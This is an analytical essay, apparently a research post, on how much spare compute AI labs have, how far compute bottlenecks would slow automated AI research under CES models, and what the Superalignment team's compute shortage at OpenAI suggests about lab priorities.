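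Short rentals, which suit a sudden burst of experiments, can be especially hard to get. CoreWeave, a large supplier of AI compute, began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. The Hindustan Times reports that suppliers often want up to 30% of the cost upfront. In September, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* described a Chinese customer who could not find a three-month rental of H100 servers, even after offering about a fifth more than the average rent in the Yangtze River Delta.

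Anthropic's short-term purchases in the third quarter show that a very rich buyer could still get a lot of compute, though some of it might otherwise have gone to other AI developers.

Getting new hardware takes much longer. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a lab could rent up to about $30 million of GPUs almost immediately, but that buying $30 million to $1 billion of them took around half a year. A $3 billion data center took one to two years, and one costing $10 billion or more took two to three years. The rental estimate was probably too optimistic by late 2026, since customers had trouble with short rentals. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier.

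Some builders are faster. xAI completed the first stage of Colossus 1 in 122 days and installed about 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 in six months. SemiAnalysis contrasts those six months with the 15 months taken by a project of Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Even six months is a long wait for AI researchers who could design a new experiment every hour.

### How soon spare capacity could run experiments

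How quickly a lab can use its spare compute depends mostly on whether it has to schedule work on idle machines, rewrite software or get machines from someone else. The gains below are rough upper limits from the best available cases, and most labs would gain less.

| Source of extra compute | Best evidence | Possible gain | Time before experiments could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle gaps in a busy cluster | Meta's research clusters | about 1.2 times | minutes for small jobs, much longer for large ones |
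| Time lost to breakdowns | 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta | about 1.2 times for those jobs | probably weeks or months of software work |
| Low MFU | xAI in spring 2026 | up to 3.9 times | probably months or longer |
| Hardware leased to a rival | SpaceXAI | over 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 alone | late April 2027 at the earliest |
| Renting from others | Colossus 1 and Anthropic's short-term purchases | depends on what is for rent | about two months for the largest known block |
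| New data centers | Epoch AI's lead times | as much as the lab can afford | usually one to three years |

xAI seems to have had the most slack in early 2026. It had a site it could do without and software that got far less from each chip than its competitors' did. Google and Meta probably had much less, if their published records are typical of their AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published comparable figures, but both were looking for compute to buy, so large numbers of usable idle accelerators seem unlikely.

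A well-run lab could still gain something from many small improvements. If the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips filled every idle gap, lost no time to breakdowns and raised its MFU from 35% to 45%, it would do 1.59 times as much useful work. With ten times as many researchers, however, each would have only about a sixth of the compute that a researcher had before. They would also have to wait for most of the extra compute, because a small experiment can use an idle GPU the same evening, but the new researchers might need months to write and test better software.

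## How much faster research would go with more compute for experiments

A lab that finds 1.4 times as much compute for experiments will probably not do research 1.4 times as fast, because its researchers still have to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. The gain depends on how well compute can substitute for researchers. Economists have a standard formula for this, and both sides in the debate about automated AI research use it.

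### The standard model

The formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

*Y* = (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the speed of research, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is the work of the researchers. All three are measured relative to today, so each now equals 1. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how important compute is. If *a* is 0.5, a lab that gets 1% more compute does research about 0.5% faster. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so if one is fixed, adding more of the other can speed up research only up to a limit. When ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes and there is no such limit.

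Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks sets *a* at 0.5 and uses ρ = −0.2 as its main illustration, which makes σ about 0.83. With these values, a lab that got 1.4 times as much compute and kept the same researchers would do research 18% faster, because 1.4^−0.2 is 0.935, the average of 0.935 and 1 is 0.967, and 0.967^−5 is 1.18.

If the lab instead keeps its compute fixed and adds researchers without limit, *L*^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, which leaves 0.5^−5, or 32. On these assumptions, adding researchers alone could make research at most 32 times as fast as today.

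The table applies the formula to the increases in compute from the two previous sections. It treats them all as increases in experiment compute, although the 1.4 is for all of Anthropic's R&D compute.

| Compute for experiments | Where the increase could come from | Speed with today's researchers | Speed with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1.11 | cancelling final runs (OpenAI, 2024) | 1.05 | 3.0 |
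| 1.4 | ending paid serving (Anthropic, early 2026) | 1.18 | 3.4 |
| 3.9 | raising MFU from 11% to 43% (xAI) | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | | 2.8 | 10 |

Extra compute speeds up research more at a lab with more researchers. With today's staff, 3.9 times as much compute makes research 1.9 times as fast. With ten times as many people, it makes research 2.2 times as fast (6.1 instead of 2.8). A lab could therefore be right to leave a source of compute unused now and start using it later.

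### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured *a* or ρ well, and changing them changes some of the results enormously.

| *a* | ρ | σ | Most that unlimited researchers could do | 1.4 times the compute | 3.9 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 1.18 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 1.18 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
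| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | no limit | 1.18 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.83 | 412 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 | 1.26 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

ρ makes little difference for the modest amounts of extra compute that most labs could find. A lab with 1.4 times the compute goes 17% faster if ρ is −1 and 18% faster if ρ is 0. But ρ matters a great deal if the number of researchers suddenly becomes very large, because adding researchers can at most double the speed of research if ρ is −1 and can increase it without limit if ρ is 0. Ruthenis's guess that AI systems might at most double the speed of research corresponds to ρ = −1.

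The weight *a* matters in both cases, and a lab's spending can be used to estimate it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a lab that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' salaries, which would put *a* near two-thirds. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 are similar. If its 5,300 or so employees each cost $1 million a year, they cost about $2.7 billion in six months. R&D compute cost at least $5.9 billion, or 69% of the two combined. Both calculations are crude, and Anthropic's includes final runs and staff who do no research. Still, they suggest that *a* = 0.5 is too low, in which case extra compute is worth more than the main illustration implies and extra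 researchers are worth less. If a lab can't buy as much hardware as it wants, the true weight may be higher still.

Setting both inputs at 1 also assumes that today's lab has a sensible balance between them. A commenter on Forethought's article questioned this because labs had about 100 times less compute three or four years earlier. If the balance was right then and only compute has grown since, unlimited researchers could now make research about 144 times as fast with ρ = −0.4, rather than 5.7 times, because the lab would have too few researchers to use most of the new compute. The commenter called this "a sort of compute overhang" and took it as a reason to distrust the formula with such a low ρ.

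Tom Davidson, the article's author, replied that neither extra researchers nor extra compute can be close to useless today, because labs pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the two are equally valuable.

### What labs' past spending suggests

The same commenter also argued from history. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, while the number of people at the frontier of AI research grew perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If researchers and compute were poor substitutes, the shortage of researchers should have become crippling and labs should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but neither seems to have happened.

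Another commenter objected that compute had also become far cheaper relative to wages, so labs would have bought more of it per researcher even if compute and researchers were fairly poor substitutes. Measuring σ requires comparing the change in the mix of inputs with the change in their relative price.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest combination of compute and staff for the research it wanted to do. It then follows that

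ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

For example, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A lab would then use about three times as much compute per employee if σ = 0.5, ten times as much if σ = 1, and a hundred times as much if σ = 2. Whitfill and Wu fitted a line through the data, allowing for permanent differences between labs, and estimated σ from its slope.

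The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers very good substitutes. With *a* = 0.5, adding researchers could speed up research without limit, and a lab with ten times the compute would do research 4.6 times as fast with the same staff.

But this calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. If a lab learns mainly from experiments close in size to its biggest model, each useful experiment takes more compute as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

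The reversal occurs because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. The price of an operation fell steeply, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Labs shifted their spending towards compute over the same period. If the price of an operation is the right measure, labs bought more compute as it got cheaper, which implies that it substitutes well for people. If the right measure is the price of an experiment, labs were paying more for something they could not replace with people.

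The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other R&D as on final runs that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. Using one ratio throughout also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second calculation is supposed to track that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong". It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which probably explains much of the equation's very close fit.

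They also estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. They have only 27 observations, but the years they list for the four labs add up to 25.

When Whitfill and Wu varied the method, the gap between the two versions remained, but the estimates changed. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating the price of compute differently reduced it to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes. With *a* = 0.5, σ = 0.89 would limit research to about 325 times today's speed, a ceiling so high that it would hardly matter in practice. Whitfill and Wu both joined Cunningham's later paper, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

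### Guesses from inside the labs in 2024

Researchers who run experiments may know things about the value of compute that can't be inferred from four labs' spending. Forethought interviewed five researchers in March 2024, and each estimated how quickly several years of ordinary progress would happen if their company had 900 times as much labor. They also estimated how much faster experiments would go if that labor were used to find the smallest useful scale for each one.

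| Researcher | Ordinary progress, and the time it would take | Speed | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times | more than from fixing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, then about 3 | "massively speeds things up" |
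| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

With *a* = 0.5, 900 times the labor makes research twice as fast if ρ is −1, 10 times as fast if it is −0.2, and 20 times as fast if it is about −0.07. The researchers' guesses therefore cover almost the whole range under dispute. Researcher 3 expected by far the most from small experiments and also the fastest progress, while Researcher 1 had low expectations for both. That fits the idea that the disagreement comes from different views of how useful small experiments are, although Researcher 5 expected fast progress without relying much on small experiments.

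The researchers also disagreed about whether the gain would last. Researcher 4's figures imply it would shrink, from tenfold for three years' worth of progress to about threefold for ten years' worth. Researcher 5's figures imply it would grow. One of the five thought that once a lab had used up the readily available advances, further work on algorithms would bring diminishing returns without more compute.

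In an interview with Patel the same month, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, reportedly guessed that the program would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, 2024). With ρ = −0.2, this implies that *a* is about 0.75 and that even unlimited researchers could make research only 4.3 times as fast without more compute. If Douglas was right, finding spare compute would have helped Google a lot, and adding researchers without it would have helped much less.

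But he was guessing in conversation about one program, and a researcher who competes with colleagues for accelerators may overestimate the benefit of having more. All these guesses also predate the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models and the widespread use of AI agents to write code. Faster coding removes one delay that kept researchers from using more compute, so extra compute may help more now.

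### Whether small experiments are enough

A lab can usually find enough spare compute for thousands of small experiments but rarely enough for many large ones, so the value of its spare compute depends on how much it can learn from small experiments.

Some methods fail at small scale. One of Forethought's interviewees cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help train it. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, which were much smaller. A lab that tested the idea only on small models might have dropped it. Participants in a later online discussion suspected that the same was true of tool use and reasoning, because very weak models can't benefit from them.

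Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that researchers routinely test a change at several increasing scales and extend the trend to the size they care about, but the trend holds for only some changes. He said teams must keep training large models partly because there are things they can't learn any other way.

Davidson noted in a 2023 talk at Anthropic that OpenAI had predicted a GPT model's performance from experiments that used 10,000 times less compute. But predicting how one design will scale is easier than choosing between dozens of new designs, each of which might scale differently.

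Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 8 and 98. If this is right, much of the progress would have been hard to see in small experiments. But researchers may not have needed a full-scale run to find each improvement, because the benefit may already have been visible at medium scale.

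Forethought argues against the view that only near-frontier experiments count, because these became scarcer over the past decade without slowing progress. A commenter doubted that they had become scarcer for any one lab, arguing that OpenAI's experiments have grown along with its models. If OpenAI spends $100 million on a model, it can spend another $50 million on 500 experiments that are each a thousandth of the model's size, the same proportions as when it spent $1 million on a model. Davidson answered that in 2015 OpenAI's biggest runs used much less than a tenth of its compute, which he thought was no longer true, but he wasn't confident. The decline in near-frontier experiments is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

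OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, so an experiment 1% of that size would have cost about $5 million. If OpenAI had spent all of the remaining $4.5 billion on such experiments, it could have run about 900, or fewer than two a year for each of 500 researchers. With ten times as many researchers, each would have had one every five or six years, so they would have had to share a few large experiments and do most of their work at smaller scale.

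One participant in the online discussion suggested a way around the shortage. A lab with automated researchers could aim for a final model that used 1,000 times less training compute than the lab had available. Experiments at 1% of that model's size would also use 1,000 times less compute, so the lab could run 1,000 times as many. According to the participant, this would sacrifice the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms. If the extra experiments made progress ten times as fast, the lab would make up the loss in about five months. This could work if the discoveries later carried over to larger models, or if the small model was good enough that the lab didn't need a larger one. It would fail if important abilities appeared only at larger scale.

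Academics and open-source developers offer a partial real-world test of whether many researchers can make up for having little compute. A commenter on Davidson's talk thought they had made limited progress compared with the top labs, presumably because they couldn't run enough experiments. But outsiders also can't see the labs' unpublished methods or coordinate as one company can, and labs use many of the ideas that outsiders publish. The comparison suggests that compute matters, but it doesn't measure how much a lab's own small experiments are worth.

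### What slower companies would achieve

Greenblatt and Lifland try to avoid these details with a thought experiment. They infer how much a lab would gain from having far more labor by considering how badly a company with far less would do. This inference assumes that the effects of gaining and losing labor are in some way symmetric.

In the standard model, that symmetry can fail. The slow company has a fifth of the staff for a week instead of a year, or about 1/260 of the labor. With *a* = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, it does about 1/60 as much research as the normal company. The fast company has 50 times the staff for 50 times as long, or 2,500 times the labor, but does only about 5 times as much research. A person could therefore agree that the slow company would be hopeless and still expect only a modest gain from automation. The formula leaves out differences in researchers' ability, which Greenblatt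 and Lifland also vary, but counting greater ability as more labor would not raise the ceiling of 5.7.

But to hold this position, you have to believe that today's labs happen to be near the point where extra labor stops helping much. Greenblatt and Lifland find that implausible because the field's compute has changed so much since 2012.

Critics in the online discussion also argued that today's methods would be useless to the slow company, which would have 625,000 H100s per researcher but only one week, less time than a normal training run takes. A company that had always worked under these limits would have developed other methods, such as automatic searches over thousands of settings and training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than a normal lab, but perhaps not by nearly as much. By the same reasoning, a lab that suddenly gained automated researchers would need time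 to adapt, though the new researchers could do much of the adapting themselves.

The commenter on Forethought's article proposed a version without the strange deadline. In it, a company has OpenAI's compute, but its employees think ten times more slowly than people, and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter thought this company would be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI, and concluded that a company with employees ten times faster than OpenAI's should be about ten times faster.

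Davidson replied that the slow employees would have more compute than they could write experiments for and would not ask for more, whereas real researchers constantly ask for it. The queues at real labs are therefore a sign that labs are not in the slow company's position. But he conceded that more compute would probably help even the slow company, which could search automatically through many designs or run all its experiments at large scale. He considered the thought experiment the strongest argument against the view that near-frontier experiments impose a hard limit.

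### Davidson's case against a hard limit

People who expect compute to limit automated research often take their value of ρ from estimates for the rest of the economy. Epoch AI, for instance, pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labor and capital. That corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4, which would limit research to about 6 times today's speed. The economic estimates of ρ that Forethought discusses range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

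Davidson thinks ρ is closer to zero in AI research for several reasons. Most of the economic studies look at short periods, which give employers little time to adapt. If a factory doubles its workforce but keeps the same machines, people get in each other's way until the managers reorganize the work. Studies of longer periods find values nearer zero. A human organization might take years to adapt, but Davidson thinks very fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

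The economic studies also tend to cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labor to capital. Forecasts of automated research apply the results to increases of a thousandfold or more, which no one has tested. And the studies count workers without accounting for workers becoming much smarter or faster, which probably matters more in research than in a factory.

Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible. With ρ = −0.4, even trillions of researchers far more capable than any human would make progress less than six times as fast, and he thinks there are too many ways to get by with less experimentation for the limit to be so low. Some improvements need few experiments. In his talk at Anthropic, Davidson said that better prompts, fine-tuning and software tools around a model can improve its performance in a particular area as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 would,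 and sometimes by more than 20. A lab that ran out of compute for one kind of research could put its new researchers on another.

His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he argues that the exact value in this range would make little difference until labor had grown more than a thousandfold. But by his own formula, 1,000 times the labor makes research 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if it is −0.2, which is more than a threefold difference.

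Davidson doesn't rule out a hard limit. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that software could advance within a year by the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, without more hardware. His claim about low ceilings is the weakest part of his case, because it is based on his own judgement and conversations with researchers, and a sceptic can accept that the ceiling is low.

He also described a limit that extra accelerators might not remove. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a lab has to run them in order. Ten such experiments that take a week each will take ten weeks, unless the lab shortens each run by spreading it over more chips, which works only up to a point. Most of the researchers in the 2024 interviews named running time as their main limit, and some of that time may come from long chains of experiments rather than a shortage of hardware. A lab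 could then have an overhang of idle chips and be unable to use it for the work that matters most. Davidson doubts that this would prevent a large acceleration, because researchers could find better experiments and make each of them faster.

### When the researchers need compute too

The two-input formula leaves out inference compute, which here means the compute used to run AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input from experiment compute, alongside human labor and the capabilities of the AI systems. A lab with plenty of experiment compute but too little inference compute leaves good experiments undesigned. With the opposite shortage, its AI systems produce ideas that nobody can test.

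Suppose a lab takes 20% of its experiment compute and uses it to run AI researchers that triple total labor. With *a* = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, research goes 1.48 times as fast. If the lab could run the same AI researchers on spare hardware, research would go 1.68 times as fast, so spare compute would be useful here even if it were unsuitable for experiments.

Labs have already begun to make this trade. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that internal coding inference's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything from trivial to very large. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any lab spends on inference for research.

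Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. For that, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests of AI models, would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that its models made them about four times as productive, after a gain of roughly 16 points since early 2025. That is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. That figure also covers only people's work. In the standard model with *a* = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, four times the labor and the same experiment compute make research 1.9 times as fast, or about 4% a point.

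Tadepalli (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Progress kept accelerating on its own in 49% of his simulations, with no growth in compute or human staff. But the compute in his model only runs AI researchers, and he says explicitly that the model does not cover a shortage of compute for experiments. So his result is best read as the chance that AI labor could drive an acceleration if such a shortage didn't hold it back.

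The most direct way to measure how much extra compute speeds up research would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to do this but expect it to be expensive, so they suggest using AI labor in place of human labor. An even cheaper option would be for a lab to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

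The survey would be useful for estimating *a*, but doubling compute is too small a change to show much about ρ. With *a* = 0.5, doubling the compute makes research 1.33 times as fast if ρ is −1 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0, and no manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With a tenfold increase, research would be 1.8 or 3.2 times as fast, which is a much easier difference to detect. A lab could try that on a small scale. If a team normally used 1% of the experiment compute, giving it ten times as much would take another 9% of the total from other teams during the trial.

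## What the safety teams' shortage of compute shows

OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI much smarter than people, but the team leading that research got far less. Ruthenis took this shortfall as a sign that the company had no compute to spare. Journalists have since uncovered more details, including which chips the team used, so we can check how well the shortfall supports that conclusion.

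### The 20% pledge

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 under Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter.

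The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. Under that plan, the team would need much of its compute only after it had built the automated researcher.

The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 GPUs at the time, gave 20,000 of them to alignment for four years, and tripled its total every year. The 20,000 would be 20% of its GPUs in the first year, 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth.

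One of the people who spoke to Kahn for Fortune in May 2024 said OpenAI also never told the team how it would count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% in each, which would be 20,000 or 5,000 GPUs in the invented example. OpenAI could also have given the team 1% or 2% for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its regular budget was far smaller, and managers routinely refused its flex requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

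Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never returned to work after the reinstatement. The sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence in the company to win arguments about the team's compute. Another source said the trouble had been there from the beginning.

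Leike resigned on May 17, 2024, two days after the news of Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

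In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* quotes the investigation's passages on the team, and Tech Brew's summary of the investigation includes both details.

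Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised 20% could have been worth more than $1 billion. If 20% was worth $1 billion, 1% to 2% would have been worth $50 million to $100 million. When Leike complained to Murati, the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

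These figures don't prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge. Kahn's source said the pledge could be interpreted as one or two percent at first and the rest in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. But OpenAI disbanded the team before its first year was over, so the team could never have received the rest.

### OpenAI's later account

In the summer of 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company rather than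 for one team. Altman made the same claim in a post the next day (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*).

A few days later, one critic wrote online that this was gaslighting. As far as the critic knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood that the compute was for Superalignment.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. It calls the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but adds that OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, which the critic accepted in a later clarification. However, the announcement dedicates the compute to aligning superintelligence and describes the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI now counts all its safety work towards the 20%, it has made the promise much easier to keep.

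The critic also argued that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team compute without giving it a plan for when it would get more. The refusals could have been justified if other work on aligning superintelligence was using the compute, but the critic did not believe that it was.

### Three explanations for the refusals

OpenAI's accelerators may have been so scarce that managers had none to spare. Managers may instead have had compute they could move but thought safety research mattered less than other work. Or the team may have been denied compute because Sutskever was no longer there to argue for it. In all three cases, managers would probably have refused most of the team's requests.

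For example, suppose you think the three explanations are equally likely. You guess that managers would refuse a request 95% of the time if compute was scarce, 80% of the time if safety was a low priority, and 85% of the time if the team had lost its advocate. Hearing about one refusal should raise your confidence in scarcity only from 33% to 37%. Ten refusals might not help much more, because all ten could follow from a single decision about the team.

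The other details are more useful, because some of them fit one explanation much better than another.

| What people reported | Compute was scarce | Safety had a low priority | The team lost its advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers routinely refused extra requests | likely | likely | likely after November 2023 |
| Most of the team's compute was on the oldest chips | likely if safety also had a low priority | likely | likely after November 2023 |
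| The trouble began at the outset | likely | likely | unlikely |
| The trouble got worse after November 2023 | likely if other teams also had less | likely only if priorities changed | very likely |

The team's use of old chips suggests that good hardware was scarce and that the team had low priority. OpenAI would have had little reason to keep the team on old chips if new ones had been idle, and a high-priority team would have had a share of the new chips even if they were scarce. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

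It is less clear whether the old cluster was full. The refusals suggest it was, because managers could have granted extra requests there with little effect on other work if some of its GPUs had been idle. But the team may have been asking for newer chips, perhaps because its experiments needed large models that ran badly on the old ones. None of the published accounts gives the size of the requests or the kind of chip.

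The timing fits the loss of Sutskever well. In May 2024 Leike wrote of "the past few months", which also fits a decline that began around the turn of the year. But demand for compute elsewhere in the company may have grown over the same months, which would have hurt the team even if Sutskever had stayed. The source who said the trouble began at the outset may also be right, since the team could have been short of compute from the start and then lost the person who made the shortage bearable.

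Murati's remark is hard to interpret. If 20% was never realistic, she must have thought OpenAI's other uses for the compute were very valuable. But her remark explains only why OpenAI would not give the team 20%. A manager could think 20% absurd and still give a little more to a team that had 1% or 2%.

### Why small amounts matter

A rough comparison of staff and compute suggests that the team was short of compute even compared with other researchers at OpenAI. OpenAI had about 500 research staff in December 2025. If it had as many in early 2024, the team's 25 people were 5% of them. If R&D got two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, as it did at Anthropic in 2026, then the team's 1% to 2% of all compute was 1.5% to 3% of R&D compute. The team would then have had 30% to 60% as much compute per person as the average researcher. OpenAI probably had fewer researchers at the time, which would put the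 team even further below average.

The same calculation suggests why the pledge was so hard to keep. With 20% of all compute, the team would have had 5% of the researchers and 30% of R&D compute, or six times the average per researcher. Other teams would have had to accept large cuts.

Smaller increases in the Superalignment team's compute would have taken much less from other work. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D other than final training runs, so 1% of that was $45 million. If scarcity alone explains the refusals, even the least useful $45 million of this work must have been worth more than the best experiment the team could not run. That is a strong claim about a company with hundreds of projects, given that some researchers at Ai2 kept GPUs busy with jobs that did nothing. But managers who can't tell which jobs are worthless may refuse every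 new request as a precaution.

OpenAI did find compute for some untested ideas during this period. Chen said it was backing its bet on reasoning models by late 2023, about when the Superalignment team's trouble was getting worse. He gave this example in hindsight and without amounts, but it suggests that a project the leaders believed in could get compute while a safety team could not.

OpenAI hasn't published how often it refused other teams' flex requests, which would be the most useful evidence here. If managers refused other teams about as often as they refused the Superalignment team, scarcity would be a good explanation, but it would be a poor one if they granted most other teams' requests. Brockman's and Chen's accounts of constant arguments over GPUs suggest that many teams didn't get all the compute they wanted, but both were describing the company in later years.

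Most of the detailed evidence comes from people who worked on the team or were close to it, and they had reason to think their own work deserved more compute. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and that fear makes it less likely that they spoke for personal gain. They also agree on the main point, that the team got far less than 20%, and OpenAI didn't deny it in its public replies.

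The most likely explanation combines all three. OpenAI was short of good chips, its managers ranked the team's work below other research and products, and losing Sutskever made the team's shortage worse. If so, Ruthenis was probably right that OpenAI had few idle modern accelerators. But the company might still have found compute for a sudden surge of research, because managers who refuse a team they rank low might well move a lot of compute to automated researchers they expect to improve the company's next model.

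### How much compute safety research could use

Some safety research could use almost unlimited compute. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, published an analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet's "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts such as a place or a kind of error. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train" the model.

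By that estimate, a single interpretability project could use more compute than a final training run. A commenter in an online discussion offered this as a counterexample to the idea that safety work isn't limited by compute. But finding every feature is an extreme goal. Researchers might learn a great deal from the first million features and then less and less, until the last million taught them almost nothing. If so, it would be sensible for a lab to stop early. The example shows that safety researchers could use a lot more compute, but not how much of it would be useful.

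Leike later described a shortage of researchers. By April 2026 he was working at Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The paper states that "alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers" and that there are far more promising directions than people to work on them. This is consistent with what he wrote about OpenAI in 2024, since he had changed companies and two years had passed, but it suggests that a safety team's main shortage can change from compute to people.

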